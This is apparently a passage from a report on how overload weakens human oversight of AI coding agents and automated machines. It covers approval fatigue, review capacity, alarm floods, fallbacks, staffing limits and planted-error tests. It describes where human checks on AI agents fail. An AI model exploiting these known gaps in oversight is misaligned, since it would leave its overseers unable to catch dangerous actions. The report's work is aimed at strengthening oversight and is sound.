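People who use AI coding agents face a faster stream of much smaller decisions. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask for permission before it runs a command, such as one that installs software or deletes a folder. Users may see dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day, and they approve 97% of them, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Mitchell and colleagues call the resulting loss of attention "approval fatigue".

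An approval rate of 97% doesn't by itself prove fatigue. Most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, as Anthropic acknowledges, and a careful user should approve those. Suppose one command in a thousand is dangerous. A user who reads every command and refuses only the dangerous ones approves 99.9%, while a user who reads none approves 100%. After a few hundred prompts, their records would probably be identical.

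Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before it starts work, so they don't agree to everything. Anthropic takes the contrast with prompts as a sign that users scrutinise plans more. That is plausible, but plans also give users more to object to. Someone may reject a sound plan because they would prefer a different approach, whereas a request to list the files in a folder gives them little to disagree with.

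Judging reviewers requires knowing how many of the requests deserved a refusal. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor and gave them a coding task in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% of those who saw it early in a session refused, compared with about 5% of those who had already seen at least 50 prompts.

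This is much stronger evidence of careless review than the approval rate, though it probably makes ordinary users look worse than they are. The testers had no code of their own to lose, and some may have assumed, correctly, that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. People who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so part of the decline may reflect which testers were left by then rather than fatigue. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was arguing for replacing most prompts with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. Even if real users catch three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they miss more than half.

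### When developers doubled their output

The best record so far of what happens to review as demand rises comes from a software company with several hundred engineers. In June 2025, its chief technology officer asked them to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in merged "pull requests". A pull request is a set of proposed changes to the shared code, which a colleague normally reviews before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

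The developers reached the target in the tenth month. The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. In their main estimate, He and colleagues attribute an increase of about 1.5 times to AI use and the rest to company-wide changes, but reviewers had to deal with all of it. The company's total volume of pull requests more than tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The typical pull request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

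| Share of pull requests that received | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a comment written by a person | 39% | 21% |
| A person's approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

Individual reviewers seem to have a fixed capacity for careful review. As the load grew, the median reviewer kept commenting on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. An approval without comment can follow a careful reading, just as an approved prompt can, so these figures don't prove that the extra reviews were careless. But if reviewers had read the additional code with the same care, they would probably have commented on more of it.

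A queue did form at first. He and his colleagues measured the time from a developer's first work on a change until it was merged or closed. The threshold for the slowest tenth of merged pull requests rose during 2025 to nearly 66 hours, then fell in early 2026. For pull requests that received a comment from a person, however, it peaked at about 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the increase. The company shortened the overall wait by sending fewer changes through careful review, and late in the period it began to let software approve some of them. A manager who watched only the overall figure would have missed the delay that remained for changes people commented on.

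Reviewers didn't give AI-written code less attention. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, those labelled as AI-written were no less likely to get a human review. They also received about 9% more comments and took about 20% longer to go from first review to merging. This suggests that the decline came from the number of pull requests, as one would expect from overload, and not from uncritical trust in AI. However, the company applied the AI labels itself and may have done so inconsistently.

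### What steady merge and revert rates leave out

The company's quality figures did not show the damage one might expect if reviewers were letting more bad code through. The share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next week or two.

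The merge rate is very weak evidence of quality here, because it partly measures how strict the reviewers are. If code gets worse while reviewers become more lenient, the merge rate can stay the same. The company had also promised to double the number of merged pull requests, so nobody had a reason to refuse them.

Reverts are better evidence because they happen after the review. They count against the idea that quality suddenly collapsed, and He and colleagues conclude no more than that. But a developer reverts a change only when somebody has noticed a problem, traced it to that change and decided that undoing it is easier than repairing it. Undiscovered security holes don't lead to reverts, and neither does code that works today but no one will understand in two years. If people read less of the code, they may also notice fewer of its problems.

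The number of reverts can also grow while their percentage stays steady. He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose by about 1.4 times while pull requests rose by 1.8 times. The company's developers were therefore undoing more changes than before, even though reverts made up a smaller share of their work. To find out whether the catch rate fell, someone would have to thoroughly review a sample of merged changes from before and after and count the faults that the original reviewers missed.

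This was a single company that paid for unlimited use of AI tools, and studies elsewhere have found mixed results. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People consistently reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate for AI-assisted ones was typically about 8 percentage points lower, but the gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so it may reflect who uses AI more than how colleagues treat AI-assisted code. The review rate was lowest for a group that the paper calls "fleet operators", where it fell below 30%. Their rate was already only about 50% in early 2024, before AI agents were in use, so the agents can't explain all of the shortfall.

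*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, where anyone can propose a change, most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review. Developers with little stake in the code got theirs approved faster, and with less scrutiny, than core members did. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found that projects merged agents' pull requests faster than people's on average, though those from four of the five agents it studied drew more comments. Agents' pull requests may merge faster because developers give agents smaller jobs. Neither merging time nor the number of comments measures the share of errors that reviewers catch.

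### Time spent managing agents

The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, according to the company's *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic warns that lines of code overstate the real gain in productivity. It expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it.

An automated reviewer now reads proposed changes to Anthropic's code before they can merge. In a retrospective test, the company found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. All of those bugs had got past the checks in place at the time, so skilled people were catching well below 100% of bugs even before the volume grew. The test doesn't show how many false alarms the reviewer would have raised, which would also have taken people's time.

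In October 2026, Anthropic published figures on how its staff work with agents. Business Today's *Is AI squeezing entry level tech jobs?* reports that the share of interactive AI sessions devoted to setting up, directing and supervising AI systems rose from 10% in autumn 2025 to 22% the following spring. These are shares of sessions, not of working hours. By August, the agents that individual employees directed were working six times as many hours as the employees themselves.

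Agents also spent about 80% of their session time waiting for a person to respond. Anthropic concludes that human attention has become the main constraint, but the figure would fit equally well if people had started tasks and then left to do something else. Either way, an agent that waits is safer than one whose user keeps it busy by approving its work without proper review, because the delay is visible and the agent does nothing in the meantime.

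The same research estimated that even non-technical employees would need half of their working time to read everything their agents produce in a day, according to Inc. Russia. Checking the figures in a report, or finding out whether an agent had left something out, would take additional time and leave less than half of the working day for the rest of the job.

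## Bringing demand within the operator's capacity

An employee who would need half her working day to read what her agents produce can't keep up by trying harder. Her employer has to give her less to read, or make sure nothing bad happens when she leaves some of it unread.

The remedies below are in rough order of preference. Those that keep demands away from the operator, or make a late response harmless, come first because they still work when she is overloaded. Extra staff, software that takes over her tasks, and better displays come later because they usually give her or a colleague more to do when the workload is high.

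### The alarm flood at Milford Haven

Excessive demands on operators' attention have been a problem in process plants for longer than anywhere else. On an old control panel, each alarm needed its own wiring and lamp, so engineers had a reason to limit them. On a computerised system, a new alarm costs almost nothing to add, and a large plant can end up with thousands.

On 24 July 1994, an electrical storm disturbed the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales and started a fire in one of its units. Operators kept another unit running, where a valve was shut although the control system showed it as open. Liquid kept flowing into a vessel and couldn't get out. About five hours later the liquid overwhelmed the flare system, which burns off waste gas. A pipe broke, and about 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded. Twenty-six people suffered minor injuries.

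An investigation by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, published in 1997, found that two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms in the last eleven minutes before the explosion. At one alarm every 2.4 seconds, someone could barely have kept up even if they had done nothing but press "acknowledge".

The alarms were one cause among several. HSE's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven*, a short case summary, also lists poor maintenance, a change to the plant whose consequences nobody had assessed, and attempts to keep the unit running when it should have been shut down. The control-room graphics also gave no overview of the process. Fewer alarms might not have been enough. But the operators had hours to discover that liquid was going in and not coming out, far longer than operators of a robotaxi or a missile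 battery would have, and the alarms took up much of the attention they needed to do it.

A summary from IChemE, the Institution of Chemical Engineers, recommends limiting the total number of alarms to what the operator can effectively monitor. Two widely used documents put numbers on that. EEMUA 191, a guide from the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association that first appeared in 1999, rates the average number of alarms in normal operation:

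| Average alarm rate per operator | EEMUA 191's assessment |
|---|---|
| More than one a minute | Very likely to be unacceptable |
| One every two minutes | Likely to be over-demanding |
| One every five minutes | Manageable |
| Less than one every ten minutes | Very likely to be acceptable |

Under the guide, fewer than ten alarms in the ten minutes after a major upset is manageable, and more than a hundred is definitely excessive. The rate at Milford Haven was equivalent to 250 in ten minutes, which would still be 125 per operator if the two operators divided them evenly.

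Under ISA-18.2, a standard from the International Society of Automation, the figures are similar. An average of about 150 alarms a day is very likely acceptable, and about 300 is the most an operator can manage. The standard has a separate target for alarm floods, because an operator could receive 100 alarms in ten minutes and 50 over the rest of the day and still have an acceptable average. A flood begins when one operator receives more than ten alarms in ten minutes, and the target is for floods to take up less than 1% of the time, or about seven hours in a 30-day month. A plant could meet that target and still have a single flood as long as the whole Milford Haven emergency.

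### How to remove an alarm

Engineers usually review the alarms one by one and ask what the operator should do when each one sounds. If no action is needed, the message belongs in a log. For each alarm that requires action, they write down the response and set a priority based on how bad the consequences are and how soon they arrive. They can then add a short delay to stop an alarm from sounding repeatedly as a reading fluctuates around its limit, and use software to silence the low-flow alarm on a pump that someone has deliberately switched off.

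One event can also set off dozens of alarms, and grouping them probably helps most in a surge. At the port, the supervisor received separate calls from eleven trucks about the same fog. If the software had recognised the common cause, it could have sent her one question, whether to stop every truck in the foggy part of the yard, and she could have answered it in the time she spent on the first call. The danger is that her answer would apply to all eleven trucks, even if it was wrong or one truck differed from the rest in an important way.

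The alarm-rate limits are based more on engineering experience than on controlled experiments, so they are better as warning levels than as proof that an operator can cope. Some of the clearest evidence that unnecessary alarms slow people down comes from hospitals. Bonafide and colleagues filmed nurses at work for *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time in a Children's Hospital* (2015). About 87% of the patient alarms in intensive care and 99% of those on an ordinary ward required no action. The more of these alarms nurses had received in the previous two hours, the longer they took to respond to the next alarm. The study was observational, and a shift with many unnecessary alarms may be busy in other ways, so it doesn't show how much faster nurses would respond if the hospital removed those alarms.

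### Setting the threshold for a request

A machine that can request help needs a threshold for how uncertain it must be before it does so. If the threshold is too low, requests exhaust the operator, as happens to developers who approve prompts from coding agents all day. If it is too high, the machine acts on its mistakes without requesting help.

The port can illustrate both. In this example, its trucks meet 1,000 doubtful situations in a ten-hour night, 20 of them dangerous, and each call takes half a minute. The catch figures are invented:

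| Trucks call when they are | Calls a night | Share of the supervisor's time | Dangers they call about | Dangers she catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly unsure | 1,000 | 83% | 20 | 8 |
| Fairly unsure | 200 | 17% | 18 | 15 |
| Very unsure | 30 | 2.5% | 10 | 9 |

The port missed twelve dangers at the lowest threshold and eleven at the highest, but it would need opposite remedies in the two cases. At the lowest threshold, trucks called about every danger, and the supervisor missed twelve. At the highest, she missed only one that a truck had called about, and no truck called about the other ten.

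The middle threshold does best because the supervisor still takes the calls seriously. *Human Probability Matching Behaviour in Response to Alarms of Varying Reliability* (Bliss, Gilson and Deaton, 1995) found that most people responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. In the port's example, 2% of calls are about a real danger at the lowest threshold, 9% at the middle one and 33% at the highest. A supervisor who can look at a camera picture has better evidence than the alarm alone, so she needn't ignore 98 calls in 100 at the lowest threshold, but she will probably look less carefully at each one.

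Thresholds for calling the operator tend to drift downwards. The log contains signs that trucks call too often, such as alarms that somebody acknowledged within a second, but it has no record of a danger that no truck called about. The port learns of that danger from an accident or a mechanic's complaint. Adding an alarm is the natural response to an accident, and nobody gets into trouble for doing so.

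In principle, a truck should call only when the expected benefit exceeds the cost:

chance of danger × chance that the operator catches it × harm prevented > cost of the call

Each request for help delays everyone else in the queue. As the operator gets busier, that delay grows and she is less likely to catch the danger, so the threshold for requesting help should rise. But a mechanic behind a container is in just as much danger when the operator is busy, so a truck that stops requesting help because she has no time must do something safe on its own.

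### When nobody answers

A safe fallback is what the system does by itself when no human answers in time. Suppose an automated truck alerts its supervisor ten seconds before it reaches a crossing, and it needs one second to stop. If it brakes by itself after eight seconds without an answer, a slow response causes a delay instead of an injury. The truck must start braking early enough to stop before the ten seconds run out.

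When an operator doesn't reply to a request for approval, the safest default is often not to act. A coding agent that gets no reply, for example, doesn't delete the folder. But delay can also do harm. An insurance claim for a treatment that a patient has already had can wait a week, but if she needs approval before an urgent operation, a week without an answer has the same effect as a refusal. The insurer might do better to approve urgent treatment by default and accept that it will sometimes pay for something it didn't owe. An agent that halts halfway through moving a database may leave it unusable, so it needs points where it can stop without damage, and it should ask for approval at those points.

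Stopping can also be dangerous for a vehicle, for example on a railway crossing or in a smoke-filled tunnel, and an aircraft can't stop at all. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco threw a pedestrian into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over to the side of the road and dragged her about 20 feet. Pulling over is sensible after many collisions, but Cruise explained in its recall notice that November that the software could attempt it when the car should have stayed where it was.

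A designer has to choose a fallback for each situation that depends only on information the machine will still have when something goes wrong. A truck with a fogged camera can't use that camera to find a clear place to park. It may need a simpler rule, such as stopping at once unless it is on a crossing, and may have to drive slowly enough for that rule to be safe.

Fallbacks can also interact, as the San Francisco blackout showed when cars that had each stopped on their own blocked the city. Fallbacks also create work for later. If restarting a stopped truck takes four minutes of checks, restarting eleven takes 44 minutes, compared with five and a half minutes for answering their calls. The port would still be right to stop the trucks in the fog, but it would need people to restart them.

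An operator may come to rely on the fallback too. If an unanswered call always ends in a harmless stop, she can easily reduce her workload by letting calls expire. The share of unanswered calls is therefore worth monitoring, because a rise may mean that she is overloaded, that she has learned which calls she can ignore, or that the machines are sending calls that don't need a person.

### Running no more than the staff can handle

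A company can also limit how many machines run, or how fast, according to who is on duty. The limit can be built into the software so that, for example, a port's dispatch system won't send out another truck unless enough supervisors have signed in.

To find the limit, the port can start with the longest time a truck can safely wait in fog, say one minute. If each call takes 45 seconds in a surge, a supervisor can begin only two within that minute, one immediately and one after 45 seconds. On the night of the accident, 11 of the 40 trucks called together. If that proportion holds, a fleet of about seven would produce two simultaneous calls, so one supervisor could oversee forty trucks on a clear night and seven in fog. If the fog might make every truck call at once, the limit would be two trucks.

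Slowing the trucks gives her more time. If halving their speed doubles the safe wait to two minutes, she can start three calls in that time, and the limit rises to about eleven trucks. Eleven trucks at half speed do the work of five or six at full speed, so the port would move more containers with seven at full speed. But a truck at half speed would hit someone with a quarter of the energy, and a port might reasonably accept the lost work for that reason alone.

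The same approach works for decisions. An insurer whose reviewer can properly handle 90 claims a day can set the software to send him no more than that. The other claims then wait in a queue that managers can see. Such limits will probably be unpopular, since idle trucks and unprocessed claims have an obvious cost.

Limits fail when people work around them. A manager may override the cap on the busiest night of the year, when it matters most, or leave a supervisor who has gone to lunch signed in. A cap on the number of code changes per reviewer encourages developers to submit larger ones. Signs of these workarounds are overrides that cluster at peak times, code changes that grow larger, and supervisors who are signed in but answer no calls. The port also has to apply the limit before the fog arrives, because trucks that have already called for help need attention before anyone can send them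 home.

### Reserve staff and urgent calls

Some surges are unexpected, and the operator then needs help from colleagues. A manager who staffs for average demand won't have anyone to send. The port's supervisor has plenty of spare time on an ordinary night, but she can't use it to answer calls from a later surge.

Reserve staff help only if they arrive soon enough and in sufficient numbers. If calls from a fleet of several hundred delivery robots suddenly rise to four a minute, and the one operator on duty can answer two, 30 robots will be waiting when a second operator arrives 15 minutes later. Together the operators can answer four calls a minute, which only matches the new calls, so the backlog stays at 30 and each robot that calls waits seven and a half minutes. With a third operator, they would clear the backlog in another 15 minutes. The company must therefore plan for more operators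 than the surge itself requires, or bring in reserve staff before a backlog forms.

As reserves, people in the building doing work they can drop, such as training or paperwork, are much more useful than people at home. Sharing a reserve between two ports is cheaper, but it fails if the same storm hits both. Reserve staff also need current skills and an understanding of what is happening. Bainbridge's process operators gained that understanding by coming in before their shift. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rotating the people who oversee AI agents to protect their attention. Rotating reserve staff through the live desk would also keep them in practice.

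Sorting calls by urgency makes better use of the operators on duty. The call from the truck that hit the mechanic was fourth in the queue, and the supervisor would have answered it in time if it had been first. She shouldn't have to sort the calls herself, because looking at eleven calls for three seconds each takes 33 seconds, longer than she usually takes to answer one.

Answering the most urgent call first can fail badly in an overload. For example, three calls might each take 30 seconds to handle and have deadlines of 20, 35 and 60 seconds. If the operator takes them in that order, she finishes at 30, 60 and 90 seconds, and all three are too late. If she skips the first call, which she can't finish in time anyway, she finishes the other two on time. The software needs to leave such calls to the fallback, which is another reason to design the fallback first.

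Sorting calls also depends on the machines' estimates of urgency. A truck that doesn't detect the mechanic may rank its call as routine. If urgent calls keep coming, routine ones may never get an answer, so their priority should rise as they wait. Long waits among calls ranked as routine, or accidents involving them, are signs that the ranking has failed.

### Giving tasks to the machine when the operator is busy

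Adaptive automation moves tasks from the operator to software when her workload rises and returns them when it falls. The software might estimate her workload from her heart rate, pupils or current tasks, and move tasks when the estimate crosses a set level. The advantage is that she stays in practice, because she still does the work herself unless there is too much of it.

Switching between manual and automated control can itself add to an operator's workload. In *Model-Based Assessment of Adaptive Automation's Unintended Consequences*, Rowan (2023) ran three experiments with 40 people each, mostly mid-career military officers in graduate school. They did several flight-like tasks at once, including a tracking task that software could take over. Automation lowered their workload overall, but pupil measurements and their own ratings indicated that workload stayed raised for up to 30 seconds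 after a change of mode.

In the third experiment, the tracking task changed between manual and automatic at 5, 10 and 15 minutes. Fifteen of the 40 participants didn't immediately notice when automatic tracking began, although they had practised seeing and hearing the six cues that signalled it. An operator who doesn't notice that software has taken over will keep trying to do the task, so her workload doesn't fall.

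Rowan found no significant drop in performance around the changes. The software recorded scores only as five-second averages, so it could have missed a brief lapse, or people may have kept up their performance by working harder. The changes came at fixed times, and the session moved between easier and harder versions of the tasks, so some of the raised workload may have come from the tasks themselves. Even so, a designer would be unwise to count on relief within the first half-minute. If the system changed mode every two minutes, the operator could spend a quarter of her time adjusting. One precaution is to have the software take over a task at a much higher workload than the one at which it gives the task back, so that small changes in workload don't cause repeated switching.

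A designer also has to decide whether the operator or the software makes the change. Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, tested this for the US Army with 24 trained aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. The aviators watched warning lights, followed radio instructions, kept a moving circle on a target and managed fuel at the same time. Each did a ten-minute session in each of four versions. In the voluntary versions, a switch turned red to suggest giving a task to the software or green to suggest taking it back, and the aviator decided. In the forced versions, the software made the change and the aviator couldn't reverse it.

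The experimenters paused the simulation at intervals to ask what was going on:

| Measure | Voluntary | Forced |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension of the situation (0 to 1) | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Perception of its current state (0 to 1) | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Score on the radio task | 69 | 44 |

These figures are averages of the two versions of each kind. All three differences were statistically significant, but the overall difference in workload was not (p = 0.205). The study therefore supports voluntary changes as a way to preserve understanding, but gives no good evidence that they lower or raise workload. With only 24 people, it could have missed a modest effect. The study also found that the software was in use for only about 6% to 15% of the time, so the method of handover had little opportunity to affect workload.

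The comprehension result may look better than it is, because one of the questions was which tasks had been automated during the previous round, and people who press the switch themselves can remember that more easily.

Estimating workload from physiological signals in real time also remains difficult, because the signals are noisy and vary between people. Vogl and colleagues avoided the problem with a computer model that assigned a workload score to each of 192 combinations of tasks. The model could project the score five seconds ahead because it had the simulation's script. A control room has no script, so a real system would react later and sometimes wrongly.

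A voluntary system leaves the decision with someone who may be too busy to make it. As a compromise, the software could suggest the change, make it if the operator doesn't answer within a few seconds, and provide an easy way to undo it. The Army study didn't test this arrangement. It would be a sign that the arrangement was failing if operators kept reversing the software's changes or trying to do a task it had already taken over.

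### Displays that take time to read

A good display can help an operator understand a problem faster. At Milford Haven, one picture comparing how much liquid was entering and leaving each part of the unit could have shown what hundreds of separate alarms did not. The HSE investigation recommended overviews of that kind. At the port, a map of the trucks' predicted paths would spare the supervisor working out each one in her head.

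Explanations help less when time is short. At 240 words a minute, a reader needs about 38 seconds for a 150-word explanation, but the overloaded insurance reviewer had only 36 seconds for a whole claim. He would have to skip either the explanation or the claim. Fluent writing and citations can also give a false impression of accuracy, according to research that Mitchell and colleagues cite. An AI agent's account of its reasoning may not reflect what drove its actions.

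The Army study also compared a plain display with one that added a panel showing the estimated workload and the levels at which the software would change mode. Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel increased workload and recommend hiding it during demanding flights, but their averages don't clearly support this. As printed, the scores for multitasking and for responding to warning lights were better with the panel, and the aviators' ratings of their workload after each session hardly differed. Aviators were also better at predicting what would happen next with the panel, scoring about 0.63 on average compared with 0.29, though they did somewhat worse on comprehension. The panel seems to have helped with some things and hindered others, so it would be premature to remove explanations from control rooms because of this study.

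A designer can reduce the effort each decision takes by putting the fact that would change the decision first and leaving the rest one click away. For an insurance reviewer, that fact might be "the policy covers this test if the patient has a deficiency; the notes record one". If reviewers almost never open the details, they may not need them or may not have time to read them. The length of the queue helps distinguish between the two.

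Mitchell and colleagues also want systems to include deliberate friction, which slows people down so that they think before approving. This makes sense for a few important decisions, but adding friction to every request in a full queue would only make the queue longer. Friction should therefore come after the other remedies have reduced the number of requests.

### Whether to remove the person

Even after these changes, some human steps may add only delay. If there is less time than any person needs to respond, the person can't prevent the harm. An airbag would be useless if someone had to approve its release. A person can also make results worse. Suppose software decides 10,000 small refunds and gets 100 wrong. If a hurried reviewer corrects 5 of those errors but overturns 20 correct decisions, the company ends up with 115 errors, after paying for the review and making every customer wait.

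Removing the step would then be faster and more honest, because nobody could claim that a person was reviewing decisions when they weren't really doing so. The company could use the reviewer's time to examine a sample of decisions thoroughly and to handle complaints. Liu and Xu similarly propose dividing work by level of risk, so that software may on its own decide routine matters such as data entry, people supervise it in moderately risky work such as content moderation, and people make the final decision where the risk is high. But risk can't be the only criterion, because some of the most dangerous situations, such as an imminent collision, leave no time for a person to decide.

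A reviewer who performs badly may be overloaded, so poor results alone don't justify removing him. If he catches 5 of every 100 errors with a few seconds per refund, he might catch 60 with enough time. A company could overload its reviewers, measure how little they contribute and use the result to get rid of them. Before removing them, it should find out how well they perform under decent conditions.

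Human review can also be worthwhile even if it rarely catches a mistake. If a reviewer catches nothing in 3,000 cases, the true rate of catches could plausibly be as high as one in 1,000. That wouldn't matter for a small refund, but if each catch prevented a million pounds' worth of harm, the review could be worth up to £1,000 per case. People who handle cases every day may also notice a new kind of fraud or a software fault that no one thought to look for, and they keep skills that the company may need when the software fails. For some decisions, such as refusing medical treatment, the person affected may have a right to human judgement even if software makes fewer mistakes.

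On balance, a company has good grounds to remove a human step if the person can't act in time, or contributes nothing even with a reasonable workload, provided that something else limits the harm. That might be a safe fallback, an independent automatic check or a way to reverse the decision. Without such a safeguard, the company shouldn't let the software act alone just because the reviewer is ineffective. It should slow the system down or not automate the decision.

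| Problem | Remedy | New risk |
|---|---|---|
| Too many requests, many of which need no action | Remove or group alarms; raise the threshold for a request | Errors that nobody hears about; one wrong answer applied to many machines |
| No answer in time | Safe fallback | Stopping in a dangerous place; many machines stopping together; extra work to restart them |
| More machines or cases than the staff can handle | Limit numbers or speed according to who is on duty | Overrides at peak times; larger batches |
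| Many calls at once | Reserve staff | Help that arrives after a backlog has formed, or without current skills |
| Urgent calls stuck behind routine ones | Sort by urgency and leave hopeless calls to the fallback | Wrong estimates of urgency; routine calls that never get an answer |
| Too many tasks for the operator to do herself | Adaptive automation | Changes she doesn't notice; raised workload for up to 30 seconds |
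| Slow or mistaken understanding | Overviews and short explanations | More to read; misplaced confidence in a fluent explanation |
| A human step that adds only delay | Remove it and keep another safeguard | Loss of rare but valuable catches, of skills and of human judgement for the people affected |

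## Testing whether the operator can still intervene

A port that limits its fleet in fog, lets its trucks stop by themselves and keeps a reserve supervisor in the building should have fewer accidents. But its plans depend on assumptions about, for example, how many dangers a supervisor catches and how much a surge slows her down. The port needs to test these assumptions before it opens and keep testing them afterwards, because its staff, software and traffic will change.

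### What workload measures can detect

The best-known measure of workload is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire people fill out after a task. They rate the task's mental, physical and time demands, their effort and frustration, and how well they think they did. According to NASA's *Cognitive Workload* (2023), such scales help determine whether someone can process all the information and carry out all the actions in the time required.

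The questionnaire is cheap and easy to use. But a supervisor who fills it in at the end of a shift has to combine seven quiet hours and five very demanding minutes into one rating, and a truck she never noticed won't have added to the workload she felt. She may also worry about how her manager will interpret her answers. Asking for a quick rating during the task relies less on memory but interrupts her.

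An experimenter can estimate how much attention an operator has to spare by giving her a less important second task, such as pressing a key when a light comes on. If she responds more slowly when more trucks call, the trucks are probably taking up more of her attention. This method doesn't rely on her opinion of her workload, but the light adds to that workload, and she may ignore it because it doesn't matter. The result also depends on which task is added, since a spoken question interferes less with watching camera feeds than a light does.

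Sensors can track heart rate, brain activity or eye movements continuously, but it is hard to tell what caused a change. In *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 3*, Hughes, Lin and colleagues (2023) advise caution with heart data when people talk or move, which operators often do.

Hamann, Kneffel and colleagues (2026), in *Examining physiological parameters of mental workload in the cockpit*, took eight kinds of physiological measurement at once from 14 airline pilots in a flight simulator. The pilots held a set altitude while entering headings they had just heard or, in the harder versions, had heard up to three commands earlier. Brain activity and heart rate were among the better indicators of task difficulty, but some measures worked better at low workload and others at high workload. Hamann and colleagues note that no combination of sensors has yet clearly outperformed the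 others. They also excluded two pilots who reported feeling sleepy, which makes sense in an experiment, but a port has to know how its supervisors perform when sleepy.

Situation-awareness probes test what the operator understands. The experimenter pauses a simulation, hides the screens and asks, for example, which trucks are near people and where truck 14 will be in a minute. This can reveal a misunderstanding before it leads to a mistake. But the pause gives the operator a rest, the questions show her what to look out for, and the method can't be used in a working port because operations can't be paused. She may also answer correctly and still have too little time to intervene.

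Awareness needs its own test because it doesn't always fall as workload rises. In *An Approach and Three-Dimension Taxonomy for Adaptive User Interfaces*, Kohn, Jacobs and colleagues (2022) argue that work on the system tends to build an operator's understanding of it, while outside distractions use up the attention she needs to understand it. Two operators can therefore report the same workload but know very different amounts about what is going on.

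### Low workload and missed gauges

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has to judge whether the workload in a proposed control room is acceptable, and it uses a reactor simulator to study ways of measuring workload. *Human Performance Test Facility (HPTF) Volume 6*, by Watkins, Grasso and colleagues, reports two experiments from this research, in which novices worked through an emergency procedure with automated help.

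One experiment compared automation that waited for the participant's consent (human in the loop) with automation that went ahead unless the participant objected (human on the loop). With the second version, people responded faster in some tasks but reported more time pressure. A designer's choice between the two might depend on whether they looked at response times or questionnaire answers.

In the other experiment, 31 people monitored gauges as a secondary task, without automated help. Their ratings and the physiological measurements both indicated very low workload, yet they were only about 60% accurate on the gauges. The workload results alone might have suggested that each person could monitor a second reactor. Watkins and colleagues warn that current assumptions about operators' spare attention may be too optimistic for new plants where one person monitors several reactors.

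The physiological measures also seemed to contradict each other. When participants had to watch for changes, light sensors on the head detected more oxygen in the brain, which suggests greater effort, but electrical recordings suggested that participants were less alert. Watkins and colleagues explain that watching for rare events takes effort and also lowers arousal. That is plausible, but the sessions were too short to show how much attention would decline over a whole shift.

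Questionnaires can still be useful despite these results. Hughes and colleagues reanalysed four earlier experiments from the same programme and found that NASA-TLX was sensitive to changes in workload and agreed with some of the physiological measures. In *Evolution of Workload Demands of the Control Room with Plant Technology*, Lin, Matthews and colleagues recommend using several workload measures alongside measures of situation awareness, teamwork and trust.

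Even together, these measures don't show how many dangers the operator catches, so the port has to measure that directly. Suppose one supervisor finds the night exhausting but catches 95% of the dangers, while another finds it easy and catches half. The port should worry about the second supervisor first. The exhausted supervisor's ratings still matter, because she may have no effort to spare if the port adds two more trucks. Workload measures can give this kind of early warning or help explain a poor result.

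### A test with planted errors

In a planted-error test, the tester inserts mistakes into the operator's work and counts how many she corrects in time. For example, a simulated truck might report that its lane is clear while its camera shows a man stepping out from behind a container.

The port should run the test at normal load and at the highest load its safety case allows, with equally difficult errors in both. It should record the share of errors the operator catches and how quickly she responds. It should also count false interventions, in which she stops a truck that wasn't endangering anyone, so that she can't pass by stopping every truck.

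Suppose one supervisor gets these results from 300 calls at each load:

| Result | Normal load | Peak load |
|---|---|---|
| Planted dangers caught in time | 24 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Planted dangers recognised too late | 1 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Planted dangers missed | 5 of 30 | 6 of 30 |
| Median response time, including waiting | 20 seconds | 75 seconds |
| False interventions | 27 of 270 | 30 of 270 |

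Her catch rate fell from 80% at normal load to 50% at peak load. But she recognised 25 of the dangers at normal load and 24 at peak load, and made about as many false interventions at both. Her judgement was about as good at peak load, and most of the drop came from answering too late, so the port should start by shortening the queue. If she had failed to recognise 15 dangers, or had stopped half of the harmless trucks, the port would also need to find out what she could see and how she was deciding.

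Thirty errors are too few to measure a catch rate precisely. If an operator catches 24 of 30, the rate is 80%, but the 95% Wilson interval, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty in a percentage, runs from about 63% to 90%. Catching 160 of 200 gives the same rate with a narrower interval, about 74% to 85%. If the safety case requires a catch rate of at least 70%, only the larger test supports it.

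A small test can still detect a large change. A fall from 24 catches to 15 is unlikely to be due to chance, although the real fall could be from about 6 to 50 percentage points.

These calculations treat every planted error as a separate trial with the same chance of being caught. Showing the same foggy picture 200 times would provide little more information than showing it once. If ten supervisors each face 20 errors, the average can also hide a supervisor who catches only half.

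### When operators expect a test

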